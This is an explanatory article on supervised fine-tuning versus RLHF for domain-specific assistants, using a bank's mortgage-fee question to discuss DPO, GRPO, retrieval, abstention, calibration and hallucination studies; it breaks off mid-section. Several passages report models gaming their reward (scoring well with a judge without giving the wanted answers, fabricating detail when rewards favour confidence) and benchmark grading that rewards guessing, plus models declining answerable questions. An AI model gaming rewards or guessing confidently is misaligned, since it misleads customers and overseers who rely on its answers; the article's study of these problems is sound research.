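# Supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF in domain-specific assistants: what it does to reliability

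## The choice between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A domain-specific assistant is a chatbot for one field, such as retail banking or medicine. Its developers usually take an existing language model and train it further. The two best-known methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In RLHF, it writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards the ones people prefer. Developers of general chatbots use both methods, one after the other. Many domain teams use only SFT and have the assistant answer from documents that a search step finds for each question. Using SFT alone may affect how often the assistant is right, how closely it keeps to its documents, and what it does when they don't contain an answer.

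*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking assistant used by more than 40 financial institutions. The paper's example of a hard request is a customer's question about the penalty for paying off a mortgage early. Suppose the bank charges 2% of the remaining balance in the first three years and nothing after that. We can follow this question through each stage of training.

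### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model, called a base model, continues the text it is given, so it may follow the mortgage question with more questions, as a web page of frequently asked questions would. It has learned a good deal about early-repayment fees in general, but about this bank's fees it has learned at most what was on the web when the developer collected the data.

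SFT turns the base model into something that answers. The team supplies demonstrations, each a question $x$ with a good answer $y^*$ that a person or another model wrote. The training loss for one demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the demonstration's $t$-th token, given the question and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration. It is zero if the model gives every token a probability of one, and it grows as the probabilities shrink. If the demonstration reads "The fee is 2% of the remaining balance" and the model gives "2%" a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; a probability of one in a hundred would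 add 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters over thousands of examples to reduce the total. Developers usually mask the question's tokens, leaving them out of the loss, as Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* explains, so that the model learns to produce answers and not queries.

Supervised fine-tuning on the answer "2%" raises its probability and lowers the combined probability of all other answers. But nothing in the data indicates that "there is no fee" is a worse answer than "two per cent", which would have been acceptable. Some theorists argue that this missing information teaches models to guess.

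### Reward-based training

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, which used some 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model then generated several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. For the mortgage question, one answer might give the 2% fee, another deny that a fee exists, and a third tell the customer to check the contract.

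From such rankings the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, which gives any answer $y$ to a question $x$ a single score. It fits the scores so that the probability of people preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two:

$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})$$

Here $r^{+}$ is the reward model's score for the answer $y^{+}$, and $r^{-}$ is its score for the other answer, $y^{-}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one answer leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. The scores can be no better than the human judgements used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A labeller without the bank's fee schedule could easily prefer a fluent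 "no penalty" to the correct answer.

In the last stage the model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the parameters to pursue this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model $\pi$ writes to questions from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, by measuring how much more probable the new model's answers are, on average, under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift. Without the penalty, the model could start writing kinds of text that were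 not in the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without the reward model or the reinforcement-learning loop. The best possible model under that objective has a known form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the question. Preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so that term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

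$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-})\,]\big)$$

Here $g(y)$, the gain of an answer $y$, is the answer's log-probability under the model in training, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, minus its log-probability under the starting model.

For each pair, the DPO formula compares how much the probability of the preferred answer $y^{+}$ has risen since the start of training with how much the probability of the rejected answer $y^{-}$ has risen. The loss falls as the gap in favor of $y^{+}$ widens, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches 80% or more of the final performance and is far cheaper to run.

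A third approach keeps the reinforcement-learning loop but replaces the human raters with an automatic check. For mathematics or code, a program can compare the final answer or run the tests, so the reward is exact. Lambert traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tülu 3 model of 2024 and its popularity to DeepSeek R1 in 2025. A unit test can't check an answer about mortgages, so teams that apply the idea to customer service tend to use another language model as judge.

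Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, did this for a customer-support agent at the company T-Tech. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Leaving aside some smaller bonuses and penalties, the reward for an answer was

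$$R = p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c)$$

where $p$ is the share of its factual claims that the agent's retrieved sources support, and $c$ measures how much it covers of the verifiable content in a human operator's reply. A fully supported answer that covers none of that content earns 0.3. One that covers all of it, with half its claims unsupported, earns 0.5.

Automatic rewards have become common alongside RLHF largely because a machine can score thousands of answers without taking up an expert's time. They are also now a standard product. AWS's *Customization techniques*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, lists reinforcement fine-tuning with code checks or a model judge alongside SFT and DPO. But the judge only approximates what the team wants, and a model can learn to get high scores from it without giving the answers the team wants.

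SFT trains a model on good answers that somebody else wrote, whereas reward-based training (RLHF, DPO and RL with automatic rewards) also uses bad ones, which the model writes itself in the reinforcement-learning versions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast exact by rewriting SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which only a word-for-word match with the demonstration gets any reward. A correct answer in different words therefore gets no reward, just like an invented one. DPO is somewhere between SFT and reinforcement learning. In the standard procedure, its pairs of preferred and rejected answers come from the starting model, but many teams reuse public datasets, where the rejected answers are another model's mistakes.

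### Answering from documents

None of these stages reliably puts this month's fee schedule into the model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies it when the customer asks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combines a retriever with a generator. The retriever converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages that match best. The generator reads the question with those passages and writes the answer. The store in the paper was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A bank's store would hold its mortgage terms, and when a fee changes, staff could replace the page without any retraining.

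A model that is given documents can still answer from what it learned in training. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the right answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy from the passages. A bank might disagree, because when the search misses the right page, the model can confidently state another lender's fee.

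SFT can address this habit directly, because a demonstration can include the passages. Katerenchuk and colleagues trained on questions paired with both relevant and distracting passages, with target answers that cited their sources. In roughly a fifth of the examples, the passages were on topic but insufficient, and the target answer was "I don't know". Answering a customer's request from documents mostly tests reading and restraint, whereas answering it closed-book tests what the model has stored, so a training method may do well at one and badly at the other.

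### Why domain teams skip RLHF

The usual first reason for choosing supervised fine-tuning over RLHF is cost. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps updating, that open-model groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. In a specialised field the raters also have to be specialists, since a lay reader cannot tell which of two answers about a drug interaction is safer. But the cost argument is weaker per example, because comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, found that allocating more of the budget to preference data than to demonstrations, for instance three to one, gave the best results. That kind of study does not account for the data an organisation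 already has. A bank, for example, has demonstrations of a sort in its call logs and help pages, but no comparisons.

RLHF also requires building and maintaining a reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training a reliable one is hard and that a poor one can badly distort the final model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process of revising preference data, safety policies and reward models. A document store also needs upkeep, but correcting a page is much less work than commissioning another round of expert comparisons.

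RLHF can also be unstable to train. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists this as a drawback, along with the method's need for many samples and its sensitivity to details such as the choice of prompts and the training schedule. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Their largest RLHF run took about twelve times as much computation as the matching SFT run.

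The reward-model and stability objections apply to classic RLHF but mostly not to DPO, which has no reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop. The software has also become easier to use. *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) offers a free toolkit that runs SFT, DPO and several reinforcement-learning algorithms through one interface. It includes 43 ready-made reward functions, among them one for financial accuracy, though that function won't cover a particular bank's fees. Even so, technical difficulty alone is a weaker reason to choose SFT than it was in 2022.

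The best reason to choose supervised fine-tuning (SFT) over RLHF for a domain-specific assistant is probably that the wanted answer often exists in writing. For example, the mortgage terms specify the early-repayment fee. Lambert explains in a lecture that people turned to RLHF for goals that are easy to judge but hard to specify, such as being helpful. Jiang and colleagues observe that where good expert data exist, developers generally start with SFT because it is simpler and more stable. They add that where a reliable reward model is also available, SFT followed by reinforcement learning typically has the highest reported performance.

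However, human-written answers can be poor training data. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 replies by T-Tech's human operators against the knowledge base and customer records available to the agent. They could verify 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. An operator who can see the customer's file may correctly say that no fee applies, but a model trained to imitate that reply learns to say so without seeing the file.

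### The preference training a team inherits

Domain teams that choose SFT instead of RLHF rarely start from a model with no preference training. Most start from an instruct model, one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, and Lambert's textbook describes preference tuning as a basic requirement for releasing a good model since late 2023. Katerenchuk and colleagues started from Google's Gemma 3 12B-IT ("IT" stands for instruction-tuned). *Domain-Specific Data Generation Framework for RAG Adaptation* (2025) built training data for three specialised document collections and fine-tuned small instruct models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Even the shortest SFT example in AlignTune's documentation loads an instruct model.

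A team that fine-tunes an instruct model on domain data skips its own round of RLHF but still builds on the developer's. The useful comparison is between an instruct model with domain SFT and the same model with domain SFT plus reward-based training on the domain's questions. Results from experiments that start from a base model may not apply, because a base model has had no RLHF.

The inherited training has drawbacks. The developer's raters judged general requests, not questions about this bank's mortgage terms. Katerenchuk and colleagues fault instruction-tuned models for being too compliant and giving plausible answers even when the evidence is missing. On their banking test, the unmodified Gemma model answered "I don't know" to only 4.3% of questions, a rate they call unsafe. Raters can also make a model too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions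 because they had told labellers to reward humility. Later SFT can also weaken whatever the inherited training did well.

### Four measures of reliability

An answer is correct if it is true, and faithful if the supplied documents support its claims. An assistant that relies on an outdated fee schedule can give a faithful answer that is wrong, and one that guesses well from memory can be correct even if the documents don't support its answer. Ouyang and colleagues tested faithfulness by counting how often models added information absent from the input on tasks such as summarisation. They tested correctness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models answer from memory. Studies use "hallucination" for either kind of failure, so readers need to check how each study defines it.

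Abstention is declining to answer. An assistant can get this wrong by answering when it should decline, or by declining when the answer is available. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated assistant gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right.

Two hypothetical bank assistants receive the same 100 customer questions, 80 of which have answers in the bank's documents. Assistant A answers all 100, while Assistant B declines 30. Both attach 90% confidence to every answer.

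| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 2 |
| Answers the documents support | 76 of 100 | 68 of 70 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Answerable questions declined | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Accuracy when 90% confident | 80% | 97% |

A gives more customers a correct answer, but four of those answers are lucky guesses that no document supports. B is far more faithful and almost never misleads anyone, but it refuses to answer ten people it could have helped. A is overconfident and B is underconfident. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a refusal scores zero, then A scores $80 - 20c$ and B scores $68 - 2c$, so B scores higher when $c$ is greater than two thirds. That is surely true for a question about a mortgage fee, but it might not be for one about branch opening hours.

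Real systems show the same kind of trade-off. After fine-tuning, Katerenchuk and colleagues' banking model scored higher than plain Gemma on answer quality and declined to answer more often, but its citation quality fell from 80.2 to 73.1 out of 100.

At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues compared an SFT agent with a GRPO agent on 500 past conversations. A judge model flagged a text answer as a hallucination if it made an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. It flagged 13.6% of the SFT agent's text answers and 8.6% of the GRPO agent's. But the SFT agent gave a text answer in 60.2% of conversations, compared with 88.9% for the GRPO agent. Per hundred conversations, the two agents therefore gave nearly the same number of flagged answers, about 8.2 for SFT and 7.6 for GRPO, and the GRPO agent's advantage was mostly that it gave about 29 more answers. The SFT agent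 did better on intent match, the share of responses that addressed what the customer needed, with 80.4% against 71.5%.

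## Theoretical arguments that imitating correct answers teaches guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model on correct answers can make it less truthful. This would apply even to a bank's assistant whose developers had checked every answer in the demonstrations. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained the argument in more detail and added a second one. Goldberg concludes that SFT alone cannot teach a model to answer truthfully from memory, and that some form of reinforcement learning is necessary.

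### Answers the model does not know

Schulman describes a pretrained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model a function that looks up facts and turns them into text. The news site The Decoder reported two examples from his talk. In the first, the question is the genre of Star Wars and the answer is "Sci-Fi". The model has that fact from pretraining, so it learns only to output facts it has stored. In the second, the question is the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the answer is "Solo". If the film never appeared in the pretraining data, the lookup finds nothing, but training still pushes the model to produce a title, so a correct demonstration teaches it to make up a name.

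Goldberg argues that in the "Solo" case the model may memorise the pair, which does no harm but helps only with that one question. Or it may generalise, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, in which case it learns to answer without knowledge. The team can't avoid this by dropping the harmful demonstrations, because nobody knows exactly which facts the model has stored. Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong, because he gives no formal proof and whether a model memorises or generalises is a matter for experiment.

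Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it scores answers the model writes itself. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so over many rounds the model should learn to rely on what it knows or abstain, without anyone having to work out in advance which facts it knows. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, including RLHF and RL with automatic rewards. The argument also applies to DPO when the preference pairs come from the model being trained, but pairs from a public dataset contain little information about the limits of that model's knowledge.

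The scope of the argument matters a great deal for domain assistants. Goldberg distinguishes three kinds of request:

- **Text-grounded:** the user supplies a text and wants an answer that rests entirely on it, such as a summary or a figure from the document.
- **Knowledge-seeking:** the user asks a factual question, such as the common causes of flu, and the model must answer from memory.
- **Creative:** the user wants a story or something else with no single true answer.

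The argument applies to knowledge-seeking requests. Goldberg considers supervised training very effective for text-grounded ones. He also proposes using supervised models that compare two texts as automatic scorers for reinforcement learning. This is close to the claim-checking reward that Stoianov and colleagues later built at T-Tech.

In the mortgage question, if a team trains the model closed-book on the bank's fee schedule, nearly every demonstration is a "Solo" case, since the bank's fees were rare or absent in the pretraining data. If the schedule is in the input, the same question and answer teach the model to read the answer from the text. The argument is therefore about as strong as it could be against using SFT to teach a model a bank's facts, but it barely applies to SFT on answering from documents. The awkward cases lie in between, as when the search step returns the wrong page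 and a request that the team designed as text-grounded becomes a knowledge-seeking one.

Demonstrations from a stronger model also teach guessing. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often, because it would imitate the same confident answers while knowing fewer facts. Goldberg adds that it may learn to decline questions it could have answered, wherever the stronger model declined. Domain teams often have a larger model write their training answers, but the difference in stored knowledge matters much less if both models work from the same passages.

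### Imitating a better-informed expert

The trouble is more general than missing facts. Researchers call training on an expert's recorded behaviour "behaviour cloning", and SFT is an example of it. Suppose the expert's answer $y$ depends on the question $x$ and also on some information $h$ that the model can't see. The closest possible imitation of the expert, given only the question, is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

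Here $P(y \mid x, h)$ is the probability that the expert gives answer $y$ when the hidden information is $h$, and $P(h \mid x)$ is the probability of that information given the question. Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to guessing $h$ by drawing it from the prior $P(h \mid x)$, then answering as an expert who had observed that value would, with the same confidence.

Suppose a bank clerk answers questions about early repayment with the customer's file open. The clerk tells the 70% of callers who are in the first three years of their loan that the fee is 2%, and tells the other 30% that there is no fee. A model trained on the transcripts, without the files, learns to answer "2%" to 70% of callers and "no fee" to 30%, at random. It is wrong for 42% of them. If the developers make it always pick the likelier answer, it is wrong for 30%. It never replies that it would need to see the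 file, because the clerk had the file and never gave that reply. Collecting more transcripts doesn't help, since the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the 70/30 mixture.

The operators' replies at T-Tech carry the same risk, since some of their claims concerned customer records that the agent could not fully see.

This problem can arise even when the expert has no hidden information. If the clerk can work out 2% of a balance mentally and so rarely opens a calculator, a model that copies the clerk will rarely use one either, even if its arithmetic is worse. Conversely, if the model already has information that the demonstrator lacked, copying the demonstrator will make it request that information unnecessarily, which wastes time but is usually less dangerous.

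Putting everything the expert used into the model's input solves the problem of missing information. Then $h$ is part of $x$, the sum reduces to one term, and the model is justified in copying the expert's confidence. This is the theoretical case for grounding. An assistant that receives the fee schedule and the customer's record can safely imitate the clerk, at least with respect to missing information.

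In practice it is very hard to give the model everything an expert knows, because so much of that knowledge is implicit. The clerk may remember that the branch waived fees during a promotion last spring, but nobody thinks to put that in the document store. The model then fills the gap from its prior without flagging it, and writes the answer in the same tone as the others, so a reviewer who reads the logs sees nothing odd unless they check the fact itself.

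A team can reduce the danger by showing the people who write the demonstrations only what the model will see. Katerenchuk and colleagues' examples, which pair insufficient passages with the target answer "I don't know", follow this principle, but they cover only the kinds of gap that the team thought to include.

### Learning from correct examples alone

Goldberg's other argument is that SFT gives the model no negative feedback. It shows the model only right answers, so a careless demonstrator can leave it with a wrong rule by omitting the examples that would expose it. For example, if every demonstration about early repayment involves a customer in the first three years, all of them fit the rule "the fee is always 2%". A low score for applying this rule to a customer in year five would help correct it, but imitation alone provides no such feedback.

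Learning theory has had a precise version of this contrast since E. Mark Gold's work in 1967. An adversary picks a "language" (a set of strings) from a collection the learner knows and reveals its members one by one. The learner must eventually settle on the right language. For many collections, the learner can't do this from members alone, because members never disprove a guess that is too broad. The learner can succeed for every countable collection if the adversary must also reveal the strings outside the language and label them as such. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recalls and extends this result.

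*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the same contrast applies to hallucination detection. Detecting a model's false outputs is as hard as Gold's identification problem when the detector is given only true statements, but it is always possible when the detector is also given labelled false statements.

These theorems provide limited support for RLHF. They describe a learner that eventually sees every string with its correct label, so they don't show what a few thousand rejected answers would achieve. They also don't require reinforcement learning. DPO pairs contain negative examples, and so does the training data of a separate checker that screens an SFT model's answers.

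Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found another reason why clean data is not enough. They compare writing a valid answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, by accepting the answers to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. A model that wrote few false answers would therefore also be a good judge. Turning this around gives a lower bound on errors:

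$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times (\text{misjudgement rate}) - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, and $\delta$ measures a weak kind of miscalibration, which the usual training loss tends to make small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term hardly matters. No pattern connects people to birthdays, so a model can't judge dates it has never seen, and the misjudgement rate is high. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), stresses that adding abstentions to the pretraining data does not remove this pressure toward errors.

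The theorem is about pretraining, but SFT minimises the same kind of loss, so some of the pressure to guess probably carries over. An early-repayment fee that appears in one document is much like a birthday that appears in one obituary. However, a fine-tuning team doesn't have to meet the theorem's conditions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed database of answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, but a bank might find that acceptable.

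### When it pays to abstain

Whether a model ought to guess depends on the cost of being wrong. Take the same scoring as for the two hypothetical bank assistants, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a loss of $c$ for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - c\,(1 - p)$$

from giving it. That is more than zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

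If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and its guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time. It gets 64 right and 36 wrong if it always answers, but 60 right and none wrong if it abstains on those 40.

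| Penalty for a wrong answer ($c$) | Confidence needed to answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | above 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | above 75% | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | above 90% | −260 | 60 |

Guessing raises the score from 60 to 64 when wrong answers carry no penalty, but lowers it to −44 when the penalty is three. Guessing and abstaining score the same at a penalty of $c = 1/9$, where the threshold for answering equals the guesses' 10% success rate.

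Most tests of language models use the right-or-wrong grading in the top row of the table, which counts an abstention as a failure. Kalai and colleagues prove, in what they admit is a trivial proof, that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an abstention below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

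OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports real results similar to the hypothetical test, using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. The o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but a penalty of 0.05 per error would put the newer model ahead.

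Kalai and colleagues later reran the two models and also told them never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. On balance, about 9% of the extra answers were right.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. In February 2026, they tested this on four leading models, with and without a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so it would have looked like a step backwards on an accuracy leaderboard. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised the scores of all four models. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of three and nine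 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Small open models respond even less to a stated penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The wording of the prompt therefore affected abstention far more than the stated penalty did. If a team builds on a model of this size, describing the penalty for errors in the prompt will probably have little effect on how often the model abstains.

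Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else also trains the model to guess, because it sets $c$ to zero. Schulman's remedy works only if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. A team that uses only SFT also favors guessing if it picks the version with the highest accuracy on its test questions. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either, because such grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

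### Weak points in the case for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only be as truthful as its reward, as Schulman largely conceded in the same talk. A reward model fitted to rankings gives little indication of how much better or more correct the preferred answer is, and the language model needs that information to learn when to hedge. Labellers often lack the facts to check a claim and end up approving what sounds convincing. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), the abstract of a later conference talk, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one such gap, where training shifts the model towards detailed fabrications if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy.

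The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point also discourages every departure from the SFT model's probabilities, including those that would correct overconfidence. If the SFT stage taught the model to bluff, the penalty preserves some of the bluffing. Developers can weaken the penalty, but then the model has more room to exploit errors in the reward. In all four model families that Moon examined, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was higher after preference optimisation than after SFT, whereas a well-designed reward ought to reduce it.

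Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a model to abstain if the model rarely does so already. It adjusts the probabilities of answers the model writes, so it can't reward an "I don't know" that never appears. If a model abstains once in a thousand answers and GRPO samples eight answers per question, fewer than 1% of questions will get an abstention. On a question the model can't answer, all eight samples will usually be wrong and score the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

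Goldberg proposes starting with some supervised training on "I don't know" and continuing with reinforcement learning. If the supervised stage raises the abstention rate to 10%, the model abstains at least once on 57% of questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which adds a reward for abstaining to reinforcement learning, reports that this kind of supervised training can help models abstain where they should, "when applied carefully". Care is needed because both methods can make a model decline too often. Goldberg considers it an open question how to set the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

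### Whether demonstrations can teach abstention

SFT can teach a model to say "I don't know" as a first step, but Schulman argues that demonstrations can't teach it when to express uncertainty, only how. The mixture formula explains why. If the people who write the demonstrations abstain on 5% of questions for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, the model learns to abstain on about 5% of similar questions, whether or not it knows the answers.

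But a team can find out roughly what a model knows before writing the demonstrations. Moon did this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using about 2,300 trivia questions. For each question, Moon estimated the chance that the model's answer was right, then trained the model to answer only when that chance exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt.

The result was poor. Trained at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the more lenient 30% threshold, which it had not seen in training. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose above 90% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the short-reply instruction still stopped it from abstaining. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the trained model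 scored above zero at the unseen 75% threshold and the original scored below zero. Moon tried one recipe on two small models, so the results are evidence that the method is fragile, but they don't show that it can't work.

Schulman's objection is much weaker for an assistant that answers from documents, because whether it should abstain depends on the passages in its input rather than on its own memory. If the passages don't contain the fee, a demonstrator can see that as well as the model can, so the demonstrations can teach when to abstain as well as how. This is the best theoretical argument that a domain team can do without RLHF.

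### Limits of the "unknown answer" explanation

Schulman's argument also assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change a model's stored facts. Several readers of Goldberg's essay objected that most teams update all of a model's weights, or add small trainable components throughout the network. In that case, training on "Solo" could add the film to the stored facts, much as pretraining would have. Goldberg accepts that models may memorise, but treats this as the less useful of two outcomes. If models mostly memorise, SFT on new facts does little damage.

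Not all hallucinations come from missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity could be Fermi but not Einstein. When models replied with only a name, error rates across eight model configurations ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The deciding fact was in the prompt, but a stronger association overrode it. Removing answers the model doesn't know from the demonstrations would not prevent this, and supplying the right document might not either.

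Another reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT model hallucinated less than the RLHF models. That comparison measured invented details in tasks where the model was given a text to work from. Schulman's argument doesn't cover these tasks, but they are the ones a document-based assistant performs.

Above all, none of these arguments gives the size of the effect. Schulman's reasoning applies equally whether 2% or 90% of the answers in the training set are new to the model. It doesn't predict how many passes over the data it takes before guessing spreads to other questions, or whether the model would make one extra error in a thousand answers or one in ten. Those numbers depend on how readily a particular model memorises and how far it generalises, so finding them requires experiments that vary the share of unknown facts and hold everything else fixed.

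## Experiments on facts the model does not know

To measure how much harm unfamiliar demonstrations do, researchers have to know which facts a model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a workable way to sort them, and several later experiments use it. Almost all of this work is closed-book, meaning the model gets a question but no documents.

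### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues used short factual questions built from Wikidata, an open database, and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and for each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to place each fact in one of four categories.

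| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Example question | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but some random samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
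| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that differed in their share of Unknown facts. They tested it on questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning can't have taught it the answers. If the model now gets a question wrong that it used to get right, fine-tuning has damaged something it knew.

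The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. The model hadn't learned most of them yet. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the damage grew with the share of unknown facts. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

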